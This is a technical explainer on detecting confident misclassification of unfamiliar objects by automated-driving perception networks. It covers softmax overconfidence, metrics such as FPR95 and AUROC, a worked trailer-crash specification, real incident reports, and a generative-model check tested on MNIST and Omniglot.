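# Detecting confident misclassification of unusual objects by perception networks for automated-driving approval

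## Why a perception network can be confident about an object it has never seen

An automated vehicle detects the road users around it with a perception network, a neural network that takes in camera images or laser scans and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a class and a score for that class, called the confidence. Most perception networks are discriminative, meaning that engineers train them to tell a fixed set of known classes apart without modelling what the members of each class look like. An object unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The network has no class for such an object but can still assign it to a known class with a confidence close to 100%.

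The best-known example is a moose that a detector labelled a pedestrian. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, trained the detector, a widely used model called Faster R-CNN, on BDD100K, a large set of driving images with ten labelled classes (pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign). The paper's text calls the moose prediction "high-confidence" but gives no number. The label is in a figure, which Datagen's *VOS*, a vendor's summary of the paper, describes in words. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, show a deer labelled as a pedestrian, in a figure whose two "pedestrian" scores are 98% and 85%. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a giraffe that a detector labelled a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

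An error like this is a confident misclassification if the score is high enough for the driving system to act on the wrong label. One remedy is to add a check, which is a second process that accepts or rejects the network's output while the vehicle drives. A generative check tests whether a model that generates images of known classes or scenes can reproduce the input. A closest-match check measures how far the input is from the most similar known example. Type approval is an authority's certification, before sale, that a vehicle type meets the applicable regulations. It covers every vehicle built to that type, so if the network misclassifies some kind of object, all of those vehicles have the same flaw.

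### From the sensor to the planner

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to turn a camera image into a list of objects. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. One network proposes regions that may contain something, and another computes class probabilities for each region and adjusts its box. Out of about 1,000 candidates, the software discards those whose top probability falls below a threshold, then deletes near-duplicate boxes. DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, outputs 100 predictions per image and is trained to avoid duplicates. Both detectors have an extra "background" class for regions with no object of interest.

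Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and a reflection strength. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) starts from a detector that turns this cloud into three-dimensional boxes. Seven numbers describe each box: three for its centre, three for its dimensions and one for its heading. Each box also has a class and a score.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates each object's speed, and a planner predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path. The class usually feeds into that prediction. A vehicle that mistakes a moose for a pedestrian will probably still brake, but its planner may predict that the animal will move at walking pace, although a moose weighs several hundred kilograms and can outrun any human. A label does not need a very high score to reach this stage. In their experiments,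 Lee and colleagues kept every BDD100K detection with a top class probability above 0.40.

### How softmax turns scores into confidence

The last layer of a discriminative network outputs one raw score per class. Softmax converts the raw scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, it is $e^2/(e^2+e^0) = 7.39/8.39$, or 88%. Multiplying both scores by five, to 10 and 0, raises it to 99.995% without changing the ranking of the classes or adding any information about the object.

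Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so it discards their overall level. Scores of −8 and −10 give the same 88% as scores of 2 and 0, although they indicate far less support for either class. The energy score, which Du and colleagues build on, keeps that information. It is the negative logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, which is −2.1 for the scores 2 and 0 and +7.9 for −8 and −10. A higher value suggests a less familiar object.

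A network may classify a moose it has never seen as a pedestrian, even though the moose in principle belongs in the background class. The network learned that class from whatever surrounded the labelled objects in its training images, which doesn't guarantee that it will classify a large four-legged shape as background.

### Far from the boundary is not close to the data

Suppose the network measures a single feature $x$. The pedestrians in its training data cluster around $x = 1$ and the traffic signs around $x = -1$. The trained network gives "pedestrian" a raw score of $2x$ and "traffic sign" a raw score of 0, so the boundary between the classes is at $x = 0$. It classifies a typical pedestrian at $x = 1$ with 88% confidence, as in the earlier example. An object at $x = 5$ gets 99.995%, even though no training example is anywhere near it. Confidence here increases with distance from the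 boundary, so it is highest in regions far from the training data. Du and colleagues show the same effect in two dimensions with a classifier trained on three clusters of points, which is overconfident in regions far from all three.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common family, become highly confident far from their training data in almost every direction. A ReLU network is made of units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. However deep it is, it divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within region $l$ the class scores are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$. The theorem's only condition is that no matrix $V^l$ contains two identical rows. Then, for almost any input $x$,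 the network's confidence in some class for the scaled input $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The proof is short. As $\alpha$ increases, $\alpha x$ moves outward along a ray. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the ray cannot leave a region and return, so beyond some point it stays in one region. There the gap between the top score and every other score grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax converts this growing gap into near-certainty. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, only increases the $\alpha$ at which this happens. Hein and colleagues proved a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from those points, the networks' confidence approaches $1/K$, the same as guessing at random.

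Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. A photograph of a moose lies within the same range of pixel values as the training photographs, so the network's confidence on it has to be measured rather than inferred from the theorem.

Hein and colleagues made some of those measurements, on image classifiers much smaller than a driving system's. They scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%, so it is easy to produce meaningless but valid images that a network is nearly certain about. The result was milder for ordinary pictures, where confidence fell on unfamiliar ones but not by enough to separate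 them reliably from familiar ones. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of those classes, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms.

### Measuring a check: one small example

Suppose a detector outputs 120 boxes, of which 100 contain a normal object with the right label and 20 contain an unusual object with a confidently wrong label. A check gives each box a suspicion level from 1 to 5. Of the boxes with unusual objects, 10 get level 5, six get level 4, three get level 3 and one gets level 2. Of the boxes with normal objects, one gets level 5, four get level 4, 25 get level 3, 30 get level 2 and 40 get level 1. An engineer chooses the lowest level at which the check rejects a box.

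| Check rejects | Unusual boxes caught (of 20) | Normal boxes rejected (of 100) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| level 5 only | 10 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| level 4 and up | 16 | 5 | 20% | 5% | 76.2% | 82.5% | 4.0% |
| level 3 and up | 19 | 30 | 5% | 30% | 38.8% | 59.2% | 1.4% |
| level 2 and up | 20 | 60 | 0% | 60% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0% |

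The **miss rate** is the share of confident misclassifications that the check accepts, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the check rejects boxes at level 4 or above, it accepts four of the 20 unusual boxes (a miss rate of 20%) and rejects five of the 100 normal ones (a false-alarm rate of 5%).

**FPR95** is the share of normal items flagged when the threshold is just strict enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. To catch 19 of the 20 unusual items in the example, the check must reject everything at level 3 or above. This also flags 30 normal boxes, so FPR95 is 30%. Papers on object detectors often use the same name for a different measure. Du and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Kösel and colleagues all choose the threshold that accepts 95% of the known objects, then report the share of unusual objects that are also accepted. In the example,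 that share is 20%. Lower is better in both versions, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

**AUROC** is the area under the curve that plots the share of unusual boxes caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual box has a higher suspicion level than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. It is 94.0% in the example, compared with 50% for random guessing.

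**Average precision** (AP) depends on how rare the unusual objects are. Precision is the share of rejected boxes that are unusual, and recall is the share of unusual boxes that are rejected. AP weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, which gives 0.50 × 0.909 + 0.30 × 0.762 + 0.15 × 0.388 + 0.05 × 0.250, or 75%. If the same check is applied to the 20 unusual boxes mixed with 10,000 normal ones, spread over the levels in the same proportions, AUROC stays at 94.0% but AP drops to 5.6%, because false alarms now far outnumber the unusual boxes caught.

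Something similar happens with real lidar data. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 94.5% and an AP of 2.1% for one variant of its method, and 99.5% and 74.2% for the best variant. The two variants differ by only five points of AUROC, but the first is nearly useless as an alarm and the second is decent. AP also depends on which group counts as the target. Kösel and colleagues report it both ways, and with normal objects as the target, a check that guesses at random would score about 83% on the 120 boxes because 83% of them are normal.

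The **risk-coverage curve** plots the share of errors among accepted boxes (risk) against the share of all boxes accepted (coverage). With no check, coverage is 100% and risk is 16.7%. Rejecting boxes at level 4 and above lowers the risk to 4.0% and keeps 82.5% of the boxes. The curve does not show whether a vehicle can drive on 82.5% of its detections.

### What detectors do with unfamiliar objects

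*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a deer classified as a car, and attributes it to the fast-growing exponential in softmax. The researchers trained classifiers on road users cut out of the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, then tested them on unfamiliar objects from ImageNet, a general photo collection. The test was rough because it used ready-cut patches instead of whole scenes, and the "unfamiliar" set included some cars. In 2022, Du and colleagues published the benchmark that most later work on camera detectors uses. It tests a detector trained on BDD100K or on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset with 20 everyday classes, on photographs from MS-COCO and OpenImages chosen to contain none of the known classes.

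Lee and colleagues provide the newest figures. A softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the known objects also accepted 81% of the BDD100K detector's detections on the MS-COCO photographs and 79% of those on OpenImages. AUROC was 76% and 77%, respectively. Using the energy score instead lowered the accepted shares to 60% and 56%, so softmax is part of the problem, but more than half of the wrong detections were still accepted.

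The BDD100K test set has 206,339 detections on familiar images and 2,382 on MS-COCO images. A softmax threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar detections wrongly rejects about 10,300 of them and correctly rejects about 460 of the MS-COCO detections, or about 22 false alarms for every correct rejection. This ratio depends on the benchmark's mix of detections, and unusual objects may well be even rarer on real roads.

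Du and colleagues had reported almost the same accepted shares in 2022, 81% and 79%. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that some of the supposedly unfamiliar photographs contained people and other known classes. After removing these photographs, they still got 78% and 77%. All three groups tested the BDD100K detector that Du and colleagues had released, so their agreement shows that the result holds on a cleaner test set but provides little evidence about other detectors. The unfamiliar pictures are also general photographs, not views from a moving car.

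Recent papers contain less evidence for lidar. Kösel and colleagues report that existing detectors often make overly confident predictions for objects outside the known categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) describes softmax scores as poorly calibrated and often overconfident even far from the training data, but it is summarizing earlier work.

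A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As Huseljic and colleagues explain, when it outputs "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.8, the object should be a pedestrian 80% of the time. They found that detectors often look well calibrated when one examines only the top class, while the probabilities of the remaining classes are inaccurate. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can fail on a moose, because calibration is an average over many detections. Among 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.96, 40 can be wrong, and all 40 may be animals the network has never seen.

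Recent calibration studies give little reason to expect that better confidence scores alone will solve this problem. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested 3D detectors on nuScenes. Two popular remedies, averaging several networks and running one network repeatedly with random units switched off, performed poorly even on familiar data and reduced accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments with changed conditions. In one, a detector applied to a different driving dataset mostly erred by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Both experiments concern known classes in unfamiliar conditions, not objects of an unknown class, such as a moose.

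The benchmark figures count only what the detector put a box around, so they leave out objects it overlooked. Montoya and colleagues found that the BDD100K detector detected nothing in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of those from MS-COCO. Detectors mostly missed unknown objects that were very different from the known classes. They more often located objects that resemble a known class, such as a zebra for a detector that knows horses, but also mislabelled them more often. A check that examines the detector's boxes can reject a zebra labelled "horse", but it cannot catch an object that has no box.

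## Deciding which errors the check must catch

"Catch unusual objects" is too vague to build or test against, because some wrong labels are dangerous and others, such as "horse" for a moose, may do no harm. A usable specification has to cover the object, the network's output and the vehicle's next action.

### What can happen to an unusual object

| What the network does with the object | What the check receives | Can a check on the label catch the error? |
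|---|---|---|
| Gives it a wrong known label that changes how the vehicle drives | A box with a label and a score | Yes |
| Absorbs it into the road or background | Pixels labelled "road", or nothing, depending on the network | Only if the network labels every pixel |
| Does not detect it | Nothing | No |
| Gives it a wrong label that makes no difference | A box with a label and a score | Yes, but rejecting the label gains nothing |

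Whether a check can catch an object mistaken for background depends on the type of network. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point. If it labels a pile of spilled cargo "road", a check can compare those pixels with what road normally looks like. A box detector that treats the cargo as background outputs nothing at that spot, just as it would if the sensors had missed the cargo. Catching this error requires a different safeguard, such as testing whether the lidar points ahead lie flat on the road.

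Robotaxis have had detection failures too. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Manufacturers write these recall reports themselves.

Whether a wrong label is harmless depends on the situation as much as on the label. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose weighting a detector's errors by how dangerous they are. They subtract the car's velocity from the object's, which treats the car as stationary and the object as moving in a straight line. The point on that line nearest to the car shows how close the object will come and how soon, if neither changes speed or direction. The weights depend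 on these two figures and on the object's current distance. When they applied the method to nine detectors on nuScenes, the detector that usually ranked best lost first place in several settings. Their measures cover objects that a detector found or missed, but the same weights could apply to wrong labels. Mislabelling a van as a truck would then get almost no weight if the van were driving away from the car.

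### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor, their word for a check, by whether it rejects wrong predictions. Most research had instead judged monitors by whether they spot unfamiliar inputs. If $f(x)$ is the network's label for an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the true label, the network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

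$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects all others. A perfect OOD detector accepts every input that comes from the same distribution as the training data. The scope changes whenever engineers retrain the network, whereas the OOD detector's target depends only on the data. The two aims conflict in two of the four possible cases:

| | The label is right | The label is wrong |
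|---|---|---|
| **Familiar object** | A pedestrian labelled "pedestrian". Both aims: accept. | A cyclist labelled "pedestrian". Spotting unfamiliar inputs: accept. Rejecting wrong outputs: reject. |
| **Unfamiliar object** | A pickup truck travelling backwards behind a tow truck, labelled "vehicle". Spotting unfamiliar inputs: reject. Rejecting wrong outputs: accept. | A moose labelled "pedestrian". Both aims: reject. |

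A perfect OOD detector would therefore accept the mislabelled cyclist, which is a miss, and reject the correctly labelled pickup, which is a false alarm. If the network has no class for the object and no catch-all label such as "other", every label it can assign is wrong, so the "unfamiliar but right" case cannot occur.

The point at which an image becomes "unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If the mildly brightened photographs count as unfamiliar, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects all of them, discarding about four right answers for every wrong one.

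They then used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect OOD detector on three familiar datasets and 27 unfamiliar ones. Across the 18 combinations of network and dataset that involved new classes, every rejection was correct, but the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images.

The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector can catch depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy classifies 10,000 familiar images and makes 630 errors. If we add 10,000 images of new classes, the network misclassifies all of them, and a perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If we add only 100, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%. Unusual objects are rare on real roads, so the second mix is probably closer to what a vehicle encounters, although many errors on familiar objects will have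 low confidence scores or do no harm.

The choice of aim also affects which check looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training examples in the network's internal feature space and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but had no such advantage when they scored the monitors on spotting unfamiliar inputs. They also found that leaving out the training examples that the network itself gets wrong (127 of 50,000 for one network) raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The same precaution makes sense for a closest-match check, since a stored example that the network mislabels could make a similar error look normal.

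Later work has adopted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. It describes the scope more loosely, as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate or "safe". That wording suits driving better than strict correctness because it allows wrong labels that are harmless.

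One objection to scoring a monitor on wrong predictions is that nobody can label errors in advance for objects nobody has seen. Guérin and colleagues say that such scoring is easy because labelled datasets exist, but those datasets contain only objects that someone thought to collect. Their monitors also learn only from the network's training data, without examples of unsafe inputs, so they can judge an input by little except its resemblance to that data.

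The reply is a good reason to build checks that measure unfamiliarity, but a weaker reason to score them on how well they detect it. Once someone has collected pictures of moose, labelling the errors takes no effort, since every label the network can give a moose is wrong. The sensible course is to build a check that measures unfamiliarity and score it on how well it catches harmful wrong outputs, using both unusual objects and ordinary ones that the network gets wrong. Neither kind of test covers objects that nobody has collected pictures of.

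### Where the fault lay in real incidents

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the software's output in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

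| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
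| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software misclassified the pedestrian throughout, but it took further faults to cause the crash. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It then used the label to predict her path, assuming that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane and an "other" would stay where it was. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

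The Tempe crash is a documented case of misclassification, but the NTSB's table contains no confidence scores, so it does not show whether the software was confident. Pedestrian was also a known class, and the labels kept changing. A check on the label might not have helped either. If the software had replaced each rejected label with "other", it would still have treated the woman as stationary and ignored her until she was directly in the car's path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

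The fault was different in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup a few minutes later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The report does not mention a wrong label. An OOD detector might still have flagged the odd arrangement, and that alarm would have been useful even if the label "vehicle" was right. A specification therefore has to name the output that must be correct, which may be the predicted motion.

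Another Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists several conditions for such a collision, including the perception system giving the pole a low "damage score". According to the road-safety blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), the software had correctly classified the object as a utility pole. If so, a check on the label would have missed this perception error.

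Several recalls from 2025 and 2026 involve hazards that the software had detected. Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses drove on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so the fault lay in prediction and planning. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November 2026 that regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked. A planning fault also occurred in April 2026, when a Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a failure to stop.

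In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the developer Avride attributes unsafe lane changes to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This confidence also relates to planning, not to the label on an object.

Other reports do not separate recognition from response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates and similar barriers to how the software detected the object or how it responded. Waymo cars also drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026) reports two more Waymo recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

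None of these recall reports documents a confident misclassification of an unusual object. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the reports are a few pages long, most leave the cause blank, and none gives the network's scores.

The NTSB investigated two motorway crashes in far more detail. In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at 74.7 and 72.4 mph (120 and 117 km/h), killing three people. Ford's system is driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road, and the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who failed to respond. Neither car braked by itself. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), because the sensors can mistake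 signs and bridges for vehicles. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, needed high confidence that the object was a hazard, and Ford did not expect it to reach that level in such conditions. The cars failed to detect and respond to real obstacles because confidence was too low, so a check that only looks for wrong labels with high scores would not have caught these failures.

### A worked specification: an overturned trailer on a motorway

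An overturned lorry can block a motorway with almost no warning. On 5 May 2021, at about 2:30 a.m., a Tesla hit one on a freeway in Fontana, California (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself*, 2021). The lorry had overturned only five minutes earlier (ABC7, *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation*, 2021). The crash shows that the hazard is real, but it is not evidence of a misclassification. Police withdrew an early statement that the car's Autopilot system was on and said they had made no final determination (Claims Journal, *Tesla Crash Victim Lauded 'Full Self-Driving' in Videos on Tiktok*, 2021).

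The specification starts with the distance the car needs to stop. Let $v$ be its speed, $a$ its maximum braking and $j$ the maximum rate at which braking can build up. The stopping distance, counted from the moment braking begins, is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{va}{2j} - \frac{a^3}{24j^2}$$

The first term is the distance at full braking, and the other two account for the time it takes to get there. The Uber test car is a realistic example. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration built up to 5 m/s³. Its lidar had a range of just over 100 m, and its long-range radar reached 180 m. At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), $d$ is 79.4 + 23.3 − 0.6, or about 102 m. If the car is to stop 10 m short of the trailer, it has to start braking 112 m away.

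| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to decide if the car senses the trailer at 180 m | Time to decide if it senses the trailer at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 50 m | 5.4 s | 1.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 74 m | 3.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 120 km/h | 102 m | 2.0 s | None |
| 130 km/h | 118 m | 1.4 s | None |

The decision time must cover everything before braking starts, including the network's output, the check and the planner's reaction. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the decision time at 120 km/h falls from 2.0 seconds to about 0.5. An engineer would use the actual vehicle's figures and should not count on swerving, since the next lane may be occupied.

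The errors that matter are those that let the car keep its speed. A segmentation network might label the trailer's pale roof "road" or "sky". A box detector with the ten BDD100K classes might label it "traffic sign", which a planner could treat as something to drive past or under. "Bus" is wrong but harmless if the box has the right size and position and the planner treats it as stationary. "Truck" is close enough to count as correct, but it is dangerous if the software assumes the object is moving with the traffic, as Uber's did for vehicles in a travel lane. A check on the label would accept "truck", so the tracker has to catch that error by measuring the trailer's speed.

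For a car travelling at 120 km/h, the specification could read:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Object | A trailer lying on its side across at least part of the car's lane, with its roof, underside or end facing the car |
| Conditions | Dry motorway, by day or night, at speeds up to 120 km/h |
| Deadline | The planner receives the rejection in time to start braking at 112 m, at most 2.0 s after the car first senses the trailer at 180 m |
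| The check must reject | "Road", "sky", "traffic sign" or any other label that would let the car keep its speed |
| The check may accept | "Truck", "bus" or another label for a large obstacle, if the box has the right size and position |
| After a rejection | The object stays in the planner's list as an obstacle |
| Miss | An approach on which the check is still accepting a dangerous label at the deadline |
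| Outside the check's reach | A trailer with no box or label, and a correctly labelled trailer with the wrong predicted motion |

The specification counts misses per approach because a single correct frame is not enough, as the changing labels in Tempe showed. At ten frames per second, the network produces about 20 outputs in two seconds, and the check may reject only some of them. The alarm threshold determines how many rejections should trigger braking.

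A late rejection still reduces the harm. If braking starts 80 m from the trailer instead of the 112 m needed to stop, the car hits it at about 63 km/h, compared with 120 km/h without braking. A test should therefore also record how late each rejection came.

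## Comparing the object with the closest image a generative model can produce

Suppose a detector labels an overturned trailer "traffic sign". A check can test that label by searching for the traffic sign most similar to the trailer that a generative model can draw. If even the closest one looks nothing like the trailer, the check rejects the label. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tried this on handwritten characters. The method is both a generative check and a closest-match check, because the model draws the closest example during the search. Related methods redraw the whole scene from the network's labels or search through stored examples.

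### How a generator makes an image

A generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. Changing the numbers changes features of the image, such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit, though nobody specifies these features in advance. Wang and colleagues used latent vectors of 10 or 15 numbers to produce images of 784 pixels, so their generators could produce only a small fraction of all possible images. The check works if images of familiar objects are close to an image the generator can produce and images of unfamiliar objects are not.

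In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as training images, while the second network learns to distinguish generated images from training images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a range of likely latent vectors, and a decoder, which turns a latent vector back into an image. It is trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping the latent vectors close to a chosen distribution.

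A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software adds random noise to an image and the network predicts what was added. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. This can take dozens to hundreds of runs of the network per image, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### One generator per class

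Wang and colleagues train a separate generator $G_k$ for each class $k$. Given an image $x$, the method searches each generator for the latent vector whose image is most similar to $x$:

$$z_k^* = \arg\max_z \; s(x, G_k(z))$$

The label is the class with the best match:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; s(x, G_k(z_k^*))$$

The similarity $s$ is the negative of the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. The similarity of the best match also serves as the confidence, and the check rejects the image if this confidence falls below a threshold. All ten generators can fail to match an image closely, because distances don't have to add up to one as softmax probabilities do. With softmax, some class always gets a sizeable share.

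No formula gives $z_k^*$, so the software draws many random latent vectors, keeps the one with the best match and improves it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. The search can get stuck on a mediocre match, which makes a normal object look more unusual than it is. With a VAE, the encoder can propose a latent vector directly, and Wang and colleagues found that this gave better classification accuracy.

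### The Omniglot experiment

Wang and colleagues first showed how an ordinary discriminative network fails. They trained one on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and tested it on about 10,000 digits mixed with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection covering 50 alphabets. They had removed characters that a person would read as digits, and they counted any label the network gave an Omniglot character as an error. Digits made up 24% of the mix, so a perfect confidence score would keep the risk near zero until coverage reached 24%.

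The network's risk never got near zero. Even at the highest possible threshold, a confidence of exactly 1, it accepted 5,644 images, of which 343 were Omniglot characters, a risk of 6.1%. So many images share this confidence because of rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, softmax returns exactly 1 once the top raw score leads the others by about 17, so all images beyond that point get the same confidence.

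The 343 characters that pass the confidence threshold are only 1.1% of the Omniglot images, but the same threshold rejects about 47% of the digits. Confidence is therefore a poor check even when it rejects most of the unfamiliar images.

The generative classifiers were slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on digits alone, but better than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image:

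| Method | Accuracy on MNIST digits |
|---|---|
| GAN with a search for the latent vector | 97.81% |
| VAE with the encoder's latent vector | 98.35% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.91% |

On the mixed set, the generative classifiers' risk did fall to zero as the threshold became stricter. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an Omniglot character that the ordinary network had classified with maximum confidence. Its distance from the closest image a GAN could produce was on the order of $10^{-2}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for digits. This tenfold gap comes from one example. The risk-coverage curve is better evidence because it includes every image.

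The best results came from a two-stage design that uses the generators to screen images and the ordinary network to label those accepted. The design's risk was at or below the ordinary network's at every level of coverage. It also suits a vehicle because engineers can add the screening stage without retraining the perception network.

Wang and colleagues screened each image using its best match across all classes. An engineer could instead search only the generator for the class that the network chose. This needs one search per object, and it could also catch a cyclist labelled "pedestrian", which a perfect OOD detector would accept.

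The variant with a separate generator for each class only works if each generator is bad at drawing other classes, which was not always true even for digits. In one error, the generator trained only on 8s produced a close match for a 5. This counts against Wang and colleagues' argument that a model trained without elephants would by definition never generate one. A more flexible generator is more likely to reproduce an object it should fail on, and the check then accepts a wrong label.

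Another error was less worrying. Neither the GAN nor the VAE could reproduce an oddly written 6, and both misclassified it. But their confidence was in the lowest 5.5% and 7.1% of their respective scores, so a confidence threshold would probably have rejected it.

A better measure of similarity, such as a network trained to judge whether two images show the same class, might catch the 5 that passed as an 8. But Wang and colleagues warn that the search can find images that such a network scores as similar to the input even though they don't look like it.

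### What small grey images leave out

An MNIST image contains one centred digit in light strokes on a black background, whereas road users appear at any distance, partly hidden, in changing light and in front of almost anything. A full-HD colour frame has 6.2 million values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no generative model that could reliably capture complex, realistic photographs. Image generators have since become far better, but the check needs one that can quickly match a particular truck in particular light and yet cannot produce an unusual object such as a moose.

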